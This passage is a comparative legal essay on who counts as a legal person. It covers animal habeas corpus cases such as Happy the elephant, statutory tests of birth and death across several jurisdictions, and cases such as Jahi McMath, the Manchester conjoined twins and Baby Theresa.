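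Finally, DiFiore thought that the legislature should decide. New York already punishes cruelty to animals, lets people set up trusts for their pets, and allows divorce courts to consider a pet's best interests. She used these statutes as evidence of a settled view that animals have no right to liberty. But she also accepted that courts, not the legislature, ultimately define the scope of the common-law writ, which weakens her argument for leaving the decision to the legislature.

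Wilson thought the word "person" was irrelevant. He would have asked whether Happy's confinement was unjust, weighing what she lost by it against what the zoo and society gained. The gain seemed small to him because the zoo had decided in 2006 to acquire no more elephants. He wanted the trial court to hold a full hearing, at which the zoo could try to prove that a move would harm her, and he did not conclude that she should leave. He considered this a modest step, and noted that even Somerset's victory had not led to a rush of petitions.

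Rivera went further and would have granted the writ at once, so that Happy could move to a 2,300-acre sanctuary in California. In her view, the right to liberty comes from autonomy itself, and the legislature may add to an autonomous animal's protections but cannot take that right away.

The dissenters had the most trouble distinguishing elephants from pigs and chickens. Both answered that selective breeding has adapted domestic animals to life with humans. This distinction is poor if liberty is based on autonomy, because a pig's ancestry does not make it less intelligent. The distinction would also let a zoo defeat future petitions by breeding more docile elephants.

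DiFiore's prediction of "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society" was exaggerated, at least as a reply to Wilson. His test would have let a judge consider the value of farming and research, and he expected few other animals to pass it. Her better reply was that a court hearing a habeas corpus petition decides whether a detention is legal, not whether the captive would be better off elsewhere. Wilson showed that the children's cases are an exception, but she probably described existing New York law correctly in general. The dissenters had a better case that the court could change that law.

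### Colorado, Michigan and Hawaii

Courts in other states have since reached the same result as New York's. In Colorado, the Project petitioned for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. At that stage of the case, Judge Eric Bentley had to accept that elephants are autonomous and cognitively complex, but he dismissed the petition because the writ did not extend to animals "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be".

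*Brief of Amici Curiae Philosophers* (2024), which supported the appeal, pointed out that under Bentley's rule, an animal's plea would not count even if it could tell the court in plain language that it wanted to be free. If the court would listen to such an animal, then being non-human cannot be what disqualifies it. The example is far-fetched, but it isolates the disagreement well, because the rule makes all evidence about an animal's mind irrelevant. Colorado's Supreme Court upheld Bentley's decision 6–0 in January 2025, holding that an elephant is not a "person" under the state's habeas corpus statute.

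Michigan's Supreme Court declined in July 2026 to hear an appeal for a group of chimpanzees, although one justice would have heard it. Utah's legislature has gone further than any of these courts by banning legal personhood for animals.

Hawaii's Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal concerning Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. They have lived there for more than 30 years in an enclosure of about 1.5 acres, according to *Should Animals Have Human Rights?* (Heaton, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). A trial court dismissed the Project's petition in 2024, and the state's intermediate appeal court ruled against it in January 2026.

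The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court heard argument on 9 November 2026 in a school theatre, in front of about 500 students. The Project's lawyer, Jake Davis, asked only for a hearing on whether the elephants should go free, according to *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity* (Angarone 2026). Wilson would have given Happy such a hearing, which is easier to grant than the immediate transfer Rivera wanted. The decision was still pending on 12 November, when Hawaiʻi Public Radio last updated *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* (Ladao 2026).

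Fahey, now retired, has taken a firmer position than he did as a judge. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, Fahey (2026) told the Hawaii court that the writ should depend on a being's autonomy and capacity for self-determination, and that the two elephants deserve at least a hearing. He disclosed that he had voted to let Happy's appeal go ahead, but reached the mandatory retirement age of 70 before it was argued. Five judges were in the majority, so his vote would not have changed the result.

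### Cecilia and Estrellita

A court in Argentina had already granted a chimpanzee the habeas corpus relief that New York's courts refused Tommy and Kiko. Cecilia lived alone in a zoo in Mendoza after her companions died, and an animal rights group petitioned for habeas corpus on her behalf. In November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio declared her a non-human legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where Cecilia arrived the following year. The judge treated a transfer as compatible with the writ. She did not give Cecilia the rights of a human being, and she based her decision partly on the community's interest in its natural heritage, not on autonomy alone.

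Wilson cited Cecilia's case and a Colombian court's 2017 order to move a spectacled bear named Chucho from a zoo to a more suitable habitat. He did not mention that other Colombian judges reversed the order within weeks. Colombia's Constitutional Court confirmed in 2020 that habeas corpus was not available for the bear.

Ecuador's Constitutional Court made a broader ruling in the case of Estrellita, a woolly monkey who had lived for 18 years in the home of a librarian, Ana Beatriz Burbano. The authorities seized Estrellita in 2019, because keeping a wild animal as a pet was illegal, and took her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. Burbano petitioned for habeas corpus to get her back, not knowing that the monkey was already dead.

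In January 2022 the court held that the constitution's rights of nature protect individual wild animals as well as species and ecosystems. It found that taking Estrellita from the wild had violated her rights, and that the authorities had violated them again by moving her without considering her particular needs. It ordered the environment ministry to write rules for such cases and called for legislation on animal rights.

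Ecuador's judges could base these rights on a constitutional text, whereas DiFiore had found no source in New York law for an elephant's right to liberty. They also set limits that address some of her fears, holding that animals' rights are not the same as human rights and that people may still eat other animals.

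## When a human being becomes a person and stops being one

The rule that habeas corpus protects only human beings was easy to apply to Happy because an elephant is clearly not a human being. Such rules are harder to apply at the beginning and end of a human life, when people agree about the species but dispute when personhood starts or stops. In most legal systems, personhood lasts from live birth to death, but the tests for birth and death vary between systems, and a single country may use different tests for different purposes.

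### Section 8 of the U.S. Code

The US Congress dealt with birth in the *Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002*. The Act's only operative provision is now section 8 of title 1, headed *"Person", "human being", "child", and "individual" as including born-alive infant* (U.S. Code 2024). In federal statutes and regulations, those four words include "every infant member of the species homo sapiens" who is born alive, however early the birth. Unlike the Dictionary Act's general definition of "person", section 8 has no exception for context, so a judge has less room to do what Justice Souter did in *Rowland* and read the word narrowly.

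The first element is species, whose meaning Congress left to biology. The infant need not look healthy or be likely to survive.

The second element is complete expulsion or extraction from the mother. A baby who is fully outside the mother is covered even if the umbilical cord is still attached, but a baby with only its head out is not yet covered. It makes no difference whether the baby came out through natural or induced labour, a caesarean or an induced abortion.

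The third element is a sign of life after the infant has left the mother's body. Breath, a beating heart, a pulse in the umbilical cord, or "definite movement of voluntary muscles" is enough on its own. Voluntary muscles are those that people can control, such as the muscles in the arms, but the movement need not be deliberate. Congress took this list almost word for word from the World Health Organization's definition of a live birth, which statisticians use to count births. The section sets no minimum time, so an infant born at 21 weeks whose heart beats for five minutes is a person for those five minutes.

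Clause (c) provides that the section does not "affirm, deny, expand, or contract" any legal status before birth, so it leaves disputes over embryos and fetuses unresolved.

Section 8 has effect only where another federal law uses one of the four words. It does not itself impose a duty to treat a newborn or set a penalty. For example, a 1986 Act requires hospitals to examine and stabilise any "individual" who comes to an emergency department, and in 2005 federal health officials told hospitals that "individual" could include an infant born alive on the premises. Federal agencies do not always rely on section 8. The Internal Revenue Service lets parents claim a child who lived "only for a moment" as a dependent, but it uses state or local law to determine whether the child was born alive.

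### Breath, human form and 24 hours of life

New Zealand's *Crimes Act 1961* defines homicide as the killing of a human being by another, so it also defines when a child becomes a human being. Under section 159, this happens when the child "has completely proceeded in a living state from the body of its mother". The child need not have breathed or have an independent circulation, and the cord may still be uncut. The section lists no signs of life, so a court has to decide from the medical evidence what counts as a "living state".

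Section 159 also covers injuries that a child receives before or during birth, if the child is born alive and then dies of them. A reckless driver who injures a pregnant woman may therefore be guilty of homicide if her baby lives for a minute after delivery. If the baby is stillborn, the driver has not killed a human being. Killing an unborn child is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years, but it applies only if the act would have been murder had the child been born, so ordinary recklessness is not enough.

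In a trial for the murder of a child under New South Wales' *Crimes Act 1900*, the child counts as born alive only if it "has breathed, and has been wholly born into the world". Breath was a natural choice for Victorian-era lawyers because a doctor could look for evidence of it after death by checking whether the lungs floated in water, although the test was unreliable.

Respirators have made the breath requirement harder to apply. In *R v Iby* (2005), a New South Wales case, a man driving a stolen car had hit the car of a woman who was 38 weeks pregnant. Doctors delivered her son by caesarean and put him on a respirator, but he died soon afterwards. He had a heartbeat and blood circulation, but there was little evidence that he had ever breathed without the machine. The driver was charged with manslaughter, so the breath rule for murder trials did not apply. The state's Court of Criminal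 Appeal upheld the driver's conviction, holding that at common law any sign of life is enough to show that a child was born alive.

New York courts have followed the same approach. New York Appellate Digest (2015) summarises a case in which a driver caused a head-on collision and doctors delivered a baby girl to save her injured mother. They withdrew life support because of the high risk of brain damage, and the baby died two and a half hours later. The court treated her as a person because she had been born alive. Later that year, in *People v Jorgensen*, New York's highest court reversed the manslaughter conviction of a woman whose baby was also born alive but died six days after a crash she had caused while pregnant. The court held that the legislature had not meant to punish pregnant women for this kind of recklessness, so the child's personhood did not settle who was criminally responsible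 for the death.

Spain had a much stricter test until 2011. Article 30 of its Civil Code of 1889 treated a child as born, for civil purposes, only if it had a human form and lived for 24 hours completely separated from its mother. Once the 24 hours had passed, the child's legal personality dated back to birth. If the child died sooner, officials recorded the death in a file meant for miscarriages. Blackstone had described a similar requirement of human form in English law, under which a "monster" that "hath not the shape of mankind" could not inherit.

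*La modificación del criterio de adquisición de la personalidad civil* (Florensa i Tomàs, 2012) explains that the waiting period was also about inheritance. Suppose a man dies without a will while his wife is pregnant, and their baby dies a few hours after birth. If the baby was a person, it inherited the father's property, which then passes to the mother as the baby's heir. Otherwise, the father's parents can inherit. The drafters did not want a family's property to pass to the widow because a baby had lived for a few hours. An unsuccessful draft code of 1851 would have required the baby to survive for 48 hours.

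By the twenty-first century, denying personality to babies who were born alive but died within 24 hours was a severe consequence for a rule about inheritance. Florensa i Tomàs counts 281 such babies in Spain in 2010. Treaties had already improved the legal position of these children, and another article of the Civil Code often returned inherited property to the father's relatives when the mother died. After Catalonia adopted a simpler rule in 2010, the Spanish parliament changed article 30. Since 23 July 2011, a child has acquired personality at live birth, on complete separation from the mother.

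A legislature can delay inheritance without denying that a newborn is a person. Under the Uniform Probate Code, a model law that some American states have adopted, a child who was in the womb when a relative died inherits from that relative only if it lives for 120 hours after birth. This is five times as long as the old Spanish period, but a child who dies on the first day is still a person for every other purpose.

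*Efectos y defectos del artículo 30 del Código civil* (2013) objects that Spain's new test does not explain how to determine whether a newborn is alive, or when it must be alive. The list in section 8 answers the first question for American federal law.

### Two thresholds in Germany

Under section 1 of the *German Civil Code* (Federal Ministry of Justice 2002), a human being's legal capacity begins "on the completion of birth". German courts apply homicide law from the beginning of birth. A child who dies during delivery can therefore be a homicide victim without ever having had the capacity to own property.

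The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied the earlier threshold in the case of a woman pregnant with twins, one of whom had severe brain damage. Doctors can sometimes end the life of one twin during pregnancy by closing the vessels in its umbilical cord, and German abortion law may permit this on medical grounds. The woman considered the procedure at a specialist hospital but did not have it. In July 2010, at 32 weeks, two obstetricians in Berlin delivered the healthy twin by caesarean and then killed the other, who was still in the womb, with an injection of potassium chloride. They recorded her death as a stillbirth.

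BGH (2020) upheld the obstetricians' convictions for intentional homicide but sent their suspended sentences back for reconsideration. It held that in a caesarean, birth normally begins when the surgeon opens the uterus to separate the child permanently from the mother. The surgeon's purpose matters because doctors can also open the uterus to operate on a fetus, then close it and let the pregnancy continue.

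Some German scholars would apply homicide law only once birth is complete, partly because that fits the ordinary distinction between born and unborn. The judges answered that a child needs special protection during birth, including against carelessness. This is a good reason, because the German abortion offence does not cover negligence, so a careless obstetrician might otherwise commit no offence against a child who dies during delivery. But the law may not have had to treat the child as a human being for this purpose, since the legislature could create a separate offence of negligent killing during birth. The judges also considered the Civil Code's later threshold irrelevant, because civil and criminal rules have different purposes.

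The BGH (2023) took the same approach to natural births, which for homicide purposes normally begin with the opening contractions. A midwife opposed to hospital deliveries had let a home birth continue for days after the waters broke, without arranging treatment for the risk of infection. The child died before delivery, so it would not have been a human being under New Zealand's definition, but the court held that a homicide conviction was still possible. It nevertheless overturned the midwife's four-year sentence and ordered a new trial, because by the time she had accepted that the child would die, a hospital transfer was no longer almost certain to save it.

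The thresholds compare as follows.

| Law | Purpose | When the child qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 8 | Federal statutes and regulations | Complete birth and any one of four signs of life |
| New Zealand | Homicide | Complete birth "in a living state", with or without breath |
| New South Wales | Murder trials | Complete birth and breath |
| Spain until 2011 | Civil law | Human form and 24 hours of life |
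| Spain since 2011 | Civil law | Complete live birth |
| Germany, Civil Code | Civil rights | Completion of birth |
| Germany, criminal law | Homicide | Opening contractions, or opening of the uterus in a caesarean |

### The Model Penal Code's circular definition

The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a model for state criminal laws. H2O's *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)* defines "human being" as "a person who has been born and is alive". Another provision, in UMKC's *Model Penal Code*, defines "person" to include "any natural person and, where relevant, a corporation". A natural person is a human being, so the two definitions are circular.

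The New York State Senate's *Homicide and related offenses; definition* reverses the terms by defining "person", when referring to a homicide victim, as "a human being who has been born and is alive". This definition leaves "human being" undefined, though it is not circular by itself.

These definitions are still useful, because "has been born" excludes fetuses and "is alive" excludes corpses. But Kiko, a chimpanzee, had been born and was alive. If his owner had shot him, only the words "person" and "human being" would have kept the shooting from being a homicide, and the Model Penal Code defines each of them through the other. No court would have trouble with that case, because judges know what a human being is without a definition. The Code relies on this knowledge, which is reasonable unless a case arises in which judges don't know whether something is a human being.

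The order of the words also matters. The Model Penal Code's phrase "a person who has been born" suggests that some persons have not been born, since otherwise the condition would be redundant. New York's version suggests instead that some human beings are not persons, as Judge Breitel held in *Byrn*. The Model Penal Code's wording was probably not meant to take a position on this question.

How a law defines the victim can also affect who counts as an offender. New York once defined homicide as the killing of one human being by "another". In *People v. Rochester Railway & Light Co.* (1909), the state's highest court took this to mean another human being, so prosecutors could not charge a gas company with manslaughter. New Zealand's Court of Appeal interpreted "another" in section 158 of the country's Crimes Act the same way in *R v Murray Wright Ltd* (1970). The same argument could be made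 about the Model Penal Code, which refers to a person who causes the death of "another human being", but courts in several American states have since allowed prosecutors to charge companies with homicide.

Neither the Model Penal Code's definition nor New York's specifies when someone stops being alive. In *People v Eulo* (1984), a man had shot his girlfriend in the head. Doctors put her on a ventilator, found that her brain had stopped working, declared her dead and removed her organs while her heart was still beating. He argued that the doctors had killed her. New York's highest court rejected this argument because it accepted that a person whose whole brain has irreversibly stopped working is already dead.

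### Two tests of death

For most of history, people died when their hearts and breathing stopped, and brain function failed within minutes. Mechanical ventilators changed this by supplying oxygen after the brain stem, at the base of the brain, stops driving breathing. The heart has its own pacemaker, so with that oxygen it can keep beating after brain function is lost. Kansas passed the first American statute recognising death by loss of brain function in 1970, and other states followed with different wording.

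In 1980 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, produced the Uniform Determination of Death Act to replace this patchwork. Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, lists its partners as the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and a presidential commission on medical ethics. Most states have adopted the Act or something close to it. A person is dead under it after either of the following:

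1. irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions
2. "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem"

Doctors must apply these tests "in accordance with accepted medical standards". For the brain test, they confirm that the patient is in a coma with a known cause, and check reflexes that depend on the brain stem, such as the pupils' reaction to light. They then disconnect the ventilator while still supplying oxygen, and see whether rising carbon dioxide in the blood makes the patient breathe.

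These standards do not measure everything in the Act's definition. According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control the concentration of urine. By the Act's definition these patients are alive, because their brains have not lost all functions, but doctors following accepted standards declare them dead. Scientific American reported that no country requires doctors to test for the loss of hormones from the hypothalamus.

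The tests of death also do not match the tests of birth. A heartbeat is enough to make a newborn a person under section 8, but under the Act an adult can be dead while their heart is still beating. Congress wanted to include every living newborn, while the Act's drafters wanted doctors to know when treatment could stop. Neither law specifies which test a court should use for a newborn with a heartbeat and no brain function.

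The word "irreversible" in the circulatory test creates a problem for organ donation. Surgeons follow the *dead donor rule*, which forbids them to remove vital organs from a living patient or to cause death by removing them. When a patient's family has agreed to withdraw life support and donate the organs, doctors wait for the heart to stop, usually allow a few more minutes, and declare death. In a newer procedure, surgeons then block the blood vessels to the brain and use a pump to restart circulation through the other organs, which keeps those organs in better condition.

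Critics argue that circulation cannot have stopped irreversibly if a pump can restart it. Supporters answer that it has stopped *permanently*, because it will not restart by itself and doctors have agreed not to revive the patient. Under the Act's current wording, the critics have the better argument, since "irreversible" ordinarily refers to what is possible, not what doctors intend. This does not make the procedure wrong, and the patient's brain will not recover in either case. Stein reported on 14 November that new guidelines are meant to protect donors during such procedures, but bioethicists still have doubts (*An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, 2026).

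### Jahi McMath

On 9 December 2013, surgeons at Children's Hospital Oakland in California operated on 13-year-old Jahi McMath's throat to treat her sleep apnoea. She bled heavily afterwards and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but on 12 December they declared her dead under the brain test.

Her mother, Nailah Winkfield, believed as a Christian that Jahi was alive as long as her heart was beating. She went to court to stop the hospital from removing the ventilator. Judge Evelio Grillo appointed Paul Fisher, a neurologist at Stanford, who examined Jahi and agreed with the hospital. On 24 December, Grillo ruled that she was dead under California law. The county issued a death certificate dated 12 December. In January, after the family and the hospital reached an agreement, the coroner released Jahi to her mother, who took her to New Jersey on a ventilator.

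New Jersey's 1991 law on death includes both tests but adds a religious exemption, which Orthodox Jews in particular had sought. A doctor must not declare death under the brain test if the doctor has reason to believe that doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. For such a patient, only the circulatory test applies. Insurers cannot refuse coverage because of the patient's beliefs about the brain test. California, by contrast, requires a hospital only to give relatives a reasonably brief time to gather before withdrawing support.

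Jahi was therefore legally dead in California but alive in New Jersey. Switching off her ventilator could have led to a homicide charge in New Jersey, but not in California. She had a right to medical care in New Jersey, and Medicaid, the public insurance programme, paid for it. She lived first in a hospital and then in an apartment with her mother, and went through puberty. She died on 22 June 2018, after bleeding caused by liver failure, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

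The date of death also affected how much money the family could claim. When they sued the hospital for malpractice, California capped damages for suffering and similar losses at $250,000, but a living patient could also recover the cost of lifelong care. Alan Shewmon, a neurologist who studied videos of Jahi, concluded that she sometimes responded to her mother's commands. The defendants' experts objected that videos could not replace a proper examination. In 2017 Judge Stephen Pulido refused to treat the 2013 ruling as final and left a jury to decide whether she still met the definition of death, but she died before a trial.

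Shewmon's evidence on her awareness is difficult to assess without such an examination. Her puberty is easier to interpret, because it depends on hormones that the hypothalamus controls, so part of her brain was probably working. She may therefore never have met the Act's own definition, which requires the loss of *all* functions of the brain. This does not show that Fisher made a mistake, since the accepted tests do not check whether the hypothalamus is working.

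An exemption like New Jersey's can be defended even if death is a biological fact that a patient's beliefs cannot change. A statute on death also has to settle when treatment stops, when heirs inherit and when surgeons can remove organs, and a legislature can reasonably respect a patient's beliefs about some of these. The form New Jersey chose is harder to defend, because an atheist who rejects the brain test for philosophical reasons gets no protection, and a child's "personal" beliefs are in practice likely to be those of her parents.

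### The attempt to revise the Act

The Uniform Law Commission set up a drafting committee in 2021 to revise the Uniform Determination of Death Act. According to Scientific American, more than 100 invited experts and representatives of interested organisations took part. A draft of the revised Act (Uniform Law Commission, 2023) was ready for discussion at the Commission's meeting in Honolulu in July 2023.

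One option in the draft would have replaced "irreversible" with "permanent". It would have required permanent coma and permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brain-stem reflexes, rather than the loss of all brain functions. A patient with a working hypothalamus could then be dead under the statute as well as in doctors' judgement.

The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops opposed this option in a joint submission, arguing that it would replace a standard of whole brain death with one of partial brain death (NCBC and USCCB 2023). This accurately describes the change in wording, but doctors were already declaring death on roughly the basis that the option described. If the objection is right, it also applies to current practice.

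A survey described by NYU Langone found that patient advocacy groups wanted doctors to be required to get a family's consent before removing a ventilator after declaring death, while medical organisations opposed this requirement. It would have let any family keep a relative on a ventilator after a declaration of death, as Jahi's did, whatever their religion and without moving to New Jersey.

A scientific problem lay behind these disputes. The original Act assumed that the brain keeps the rest of the body working together, so the body would soon fail without it. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on the Act's history, reports that the revisers learned this was wrong, because a body can remain biologically alive for years after a diagnosis of brain death. Those who thought that death means the end of the organism then had a reason to reject the brain test altogether. Others could still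 defend the test by arguing that a person has died once consciousness and the ability to breathe are permanently lost, but this is closer to a view about what matters in a human life than a biological finding.

The Commission paused the work indefinitely in autumn 2023 because it feared that too few states would adopt any new text. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024), written by the committee's leaders, also describes the effort as paused, while the commentary on the Act's history treats it as abandoned. The 1980 wording therefore remains the model. In October 2023, American medical societies published a guideline that lets doctors declare brain death even if the hypothalamus still produces hormones. The guideline makes practice more consistent but does not change the Act's words "all functions of the entire brain", which a family can still cite in court.

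### Legally dead but alive

A court can also declare someone dead without a body. Donald Miller left his home in Ohio in 1986 and lost contact with his family. Ohio law lets a court presume a person dead after a five-year absence, and in 1994 a probate court declared Miller dead. His former wife had asked for the ruling so that their daughters could receive Social Security benefits.

Miller returned to Ohio around 2005. In 2013 he asked the same court to reverse the ruling because he wanted a driver's licence and a working Social Security number. Miller was in the courtroom, and Judge Allan Davis remarked that he appeared to be in good health. But Davis refused the request, telling him "you're still deceased as far as the law is concerned", because Ohio allowed a court to cancel a declaration of death only within three years, and 19 had passed.

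There are good reasons for a time limit. After a declaration of death, heirs receive property, insurers pay claims and spouses remarry, and all of them need to know that a court will not undo this decades later. Miller's former wife opposed his request because she feared having to repay the benefits. But these reasons apply only to what happened while Miller was missing. Ohio could have protected the family's payments and still recognised him as legally alive from 2013 onwards. English law generally allows six years to restore a dissolved company, which is longer than Ohio's limit for people.

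Miller remained a person for some legal purposes after the ruling. He could petition a court and receive a decision. If somebody had killed him, a prosecutor could presumably have charged the killer with murder, because homicide law depends on whether the victim was actually alive. The ruling mainly stopped him from using official systems that rely on death records.

Rhode Island's "civil death" statute treated prisoners serving life sentences as dead with respect to property, marriage and civil rights, as if they had died naturally at the time of conviction. One of them, Cody-Allen Zab, burned himself on a hot pipe and could not sue the prison because he was civilly dead. In *Zab v. Rhode Island Department of Corrections* (2022), the state's Supreme Court struck the statute down because it denied prisoners access to the courts.

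## Human bodies that no definition fits

Nobody doubted that Donald Miller and Cody-Allen Zab were human beings, regardless of what Ohio and Rhode Island recorded about them. Occasionally, though, a court must decide a case in which people disagree about whether a body is human, whether it is alive, or whether it is one person or two, and no statute settles the question. English lawyers once had a harsh rule for some of these cases.

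### The "monster" rule

From the thirteenth century, English jurists held that children they called monsters could not inherit. Sharpe (2007), in *Foucault’s Monsters, the Abnormal Individual and the Challenge of English Law*, traces the rule to Bracton, who excluded any "monster or a prodigy" from a person's children. Bracton still counted a child with six fingers, a hunched back or useless limbs. Britton, a treatise of the same century, excluded children with three hands or feet. In 1590 Henry Swinburne, a church-court judge, gave examples of monsters with the head of a dog, an ass, a raven or a duck, and reasoned that the law does not presume a human soul in so strange a shape. Blackstone's eighteenth-century version covered only births that resembled an animal, but a resemblance "in any part" was enough.

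These writers seem to have assumed, wrongly, that such births resulted from sex between a woman and an animal. If that had been true, the rule would have made some sense, because the husband would not have been the father and his land would have passed to something half human. In fact, any real child who fell under the rule would have been a disabled human infant. Medical writers began to give natural explanations for unusual births in the sixteenth century, but the more than twenty editions of Blackstone published in England after his death all included the passage on monsters, and Sharpe finds that the category survived until the mid-nineteenth century.

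The rule then seems to have fallen out of use, but traces of it lasted longer in criminal law. English lawyers still define murder partly in the words of the seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke, as the unlawful killing of a "reasonable creature". In 2000 *Archbold*, the standard handbook for criminal lawyers, still suggested that "reasonable" referred to the victim's appearance and could exclude "monstrous births". That September, three judges had to consider the suggestion because a hospital had asked whether its surgeons could lawfully separate conjoined twins.

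### Jodie and Mary

The Court of Appeal case *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001) concerned twin girls whom the judges called Jodie and Mary. The girls were joined at the pelvis, but each had her own brain, heart, lungs, arms and legs. Mary's brain was severely underdeveloped and her lungs did not work. Her heart did less than a tenth of the work of circulating her blood, and she survived because a shared artery brought her oxygenated blood from Jodie.

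Doctors expected the strain to make Jodie's heart fail, probably within three to six months, which would kill both girls. A planned separation carried about a 6% risk of death for Jodie, compared with 60% for an emergency operation. But the surgeons would have to clamp the shared artery, which would kill Mary within minutes. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, regarded the twins as equals and could not agree to kill one to save the other, so the hospital, in Manchester, asked the court for permission to operate.

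All the parties accepted that Mary was alive and a separate person from Jodie. The judges raised the question themselves because some commentators had doubted it and older cases gave the doubt some support. In *R v Handley* (1874), a judge had told a jury that a child is born alive if it lives by breathing through its own lungs alone, without any help from its connection with its mother. Lord Justice Brooke, one of the three judges in the twins' case, had adopted a similar definition in an earlier case. Mary had struggled to breathe after birth, but her lungs had never supported her, so on a literal reading the definition excluded her.

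Lord Justice Ward replied that the definition concerned a child's dependence on its mother, and that Brooke had surely not been thinking of conjoined twins. Mary no longer depended on her mother. At birth she had a regular heartbeat and moved all her limbs, and either would have been enough for her to count as born alive under section 8 of the U.S. Code. Her doctors considered the twins separate individuals because they had two brains and were awake at different times. Ward thought it would be contrary to common sense to deny that Mary was alive or that there were two people. He therefore saw no need to examine the law in depth, and settled the matter in little more than a page of a report over 100 pages long.

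Ward was surely right about Mary, but he gave no general test for counting the people in a shared body. Lord Justice Robert Walker came closer by contrasting her with a parasitic twin, which develops so incompletely that it is only an attachment to the other child. Mary and Jodie each had a brain and a nearly complete body. His contrast does not settle intermediate cases, such as an attached twin with a head but little else of a body.

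The judges also rejected the "monster" rule. Ward called the old idea "repugnant", and Brooke accepted an argument from Nicola Davies, a lawyer assisting the court, that an intruder who broke into the hospital and stabbed Mary to death would clearly be guilty of homicide. The example is persuasive, but Davies accepted that a creature might fall outside the law of murder in "the most extreme cases", and neither she nor Brooke described such a case.

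### How the court authorised the operation

Once the judges had decided that the law of murder protected Mary, they had to explain why the surgeons could lawfully kill her. The trial judge had compared the operation to ending an unconscious patient's tube feeding, because the operation would withdraw Mary's blood supply. The Court of Appeal rejected this comparison because the surgeons would have to cut into Mary's body. Ward and Brooke added that, under English criminal law, surgeons who knew her death was virtually certain would intend to kill her.

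Ward relied mainly on a conflict of duties. The doctors had a duty to Mary not to operate and a duty to Jodie to operate, and because they could not fulfil both, the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He also compared the operation to self-defence. A six-year-old who fires a gun at everyone in a playground is too young to commit a crime, but someone may lawfully kill him to protect the other children. Mary was also legally innocent, but Ward wrote that she was "killing Jodie" by draining her blood.

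Brooke relied on necessity, a defence for someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. The main obstacle was *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which two shipwrecked sailors were found guilty of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy. The court there had asked who could be trusted to decide that such a killing was necessary, and how anyone could compare the value of two lives. Brooke answered that nobody had to choose between the twins, because Mary was "self-designated for a very early death". He found that the operation was needed to avoid an irreparable evil, would do no more than was necessary, and would not cause disproportionate harm.

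Walker emphasised that the surgeons' purpose was to save Jodie, not to kill Mary. He also thought the operation was in Mary's own interests because it would give her a separate, whole body, but Ward called this benefit "wholly illusory" because Mary would be dead before she could enjoy it.

Brooke's reasoning is better but still open to objection, because he insisted that the quality of each girl's life was irrelevant and then relied on the fact that Mary would soon die anyway. He could reply that how long someone can live is different from how much her life is worth. That distinction is real, but Mary still stood to lose several months of her short life.

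Ward tried to limit the ruling to cases with three features. It must be impossible to save one person without killing the other, the second person's survival must inevitably kill the first within a short time, and the second must be unable to live independently even with medical help. Surgeons separated the twins in November 2000, and Mary died while Jodie survived. Wheeler (2019), in *Separating conjoined twins*, doubts that surgeons could safely rely on the ruling today, and thinks they might have to persuade a jury that they had not committed murder or that they had a defence.

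### Baby Theresa

Nobody in the twins' case asked the court to declare Mary dead, but eight years earlier, parents in Florida had asked a court to declare their newborn daughter, Theresa, dead. She had anencephaly, a condition in which much of the skull and upper brain never forms. Her brain stem could keep her heart beating and, for most of her life, her lungs working, but she could never become conscious. Babies with anencephaly usually die within days.

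Theresa's parents learned of the condition in about the eighth month of pregnancy. They continued the pregnancy and agreed to a caesarean, hoping it would do less damage to her organs and that surgeons could transplant them into other children. According to the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re T.A.C.P.* (1992), 30% to 50% of American children under two who needed a transplant died while waiting. Theresa's organs would probably be useless if doctors waited for her brain stem to stop working, but removing her vital organs earlier would kill her. Her parents therefore asked the hospital's staff to declare her already dead. The staff refused because they feared prosecution or a lawsuit.

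The trial judge, Estella Moriarty, also refused, saying, "Death is fact, not an opinion" (Los Angeles Times, *When the State Makes a Family Tragedy Worse*). The Roanoke Times reported that she would have let doctors take organs whose removal did not kill the baby. Theresa died nine days after her birth (Los Angeles Times, *Life Ruling for Baby With Brain Defect Upheld*, 1992). The state's highest court ruled on the case anyway, because the problem could recur and each child would die before an appeal was over.

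Justice Gerald Kogan first found that Moriarty had applied the wrong law. She had relied on Florida's brain-death statute, which covered only patients whose breathing and circulation depended on machines. Theresa had been on a ventilator for part of her life but was breathing unaided by the time of the hearing. The state's law on birth records counted her as a live birth, and its list of signs of life was nearly the same as the one in section 8. Kogan thought this helpful but not decisive, because that law did not deal with organ donation.

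No statute applied, so the court adopted the circulatory test as Florida common law for anyone not on life support. Under that test, Theresa had been alive because she had been breathing and her heart had been beating.

The remaining issue was whether the court should add a rule that babies with anencephaly are dead from birth. Florida's courts change the common law only when public necessity or fundamental rights require it, and Kogan found no agreement that either did. Doctors had reported only twelve successful transplants from such babies by 1990. Some experts, including Alan Shewmon, the neurologist who later studied Jahi McMath, argued that the organs were seldom usable. Others feared that doctors would start taking organs from babies with less severe conditions, which some physicians had already proposed. The court declined to say who was right. Florida's legislature had considered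 a bill in 1988 to include anencephaly in the definition of death, but it never left committee.

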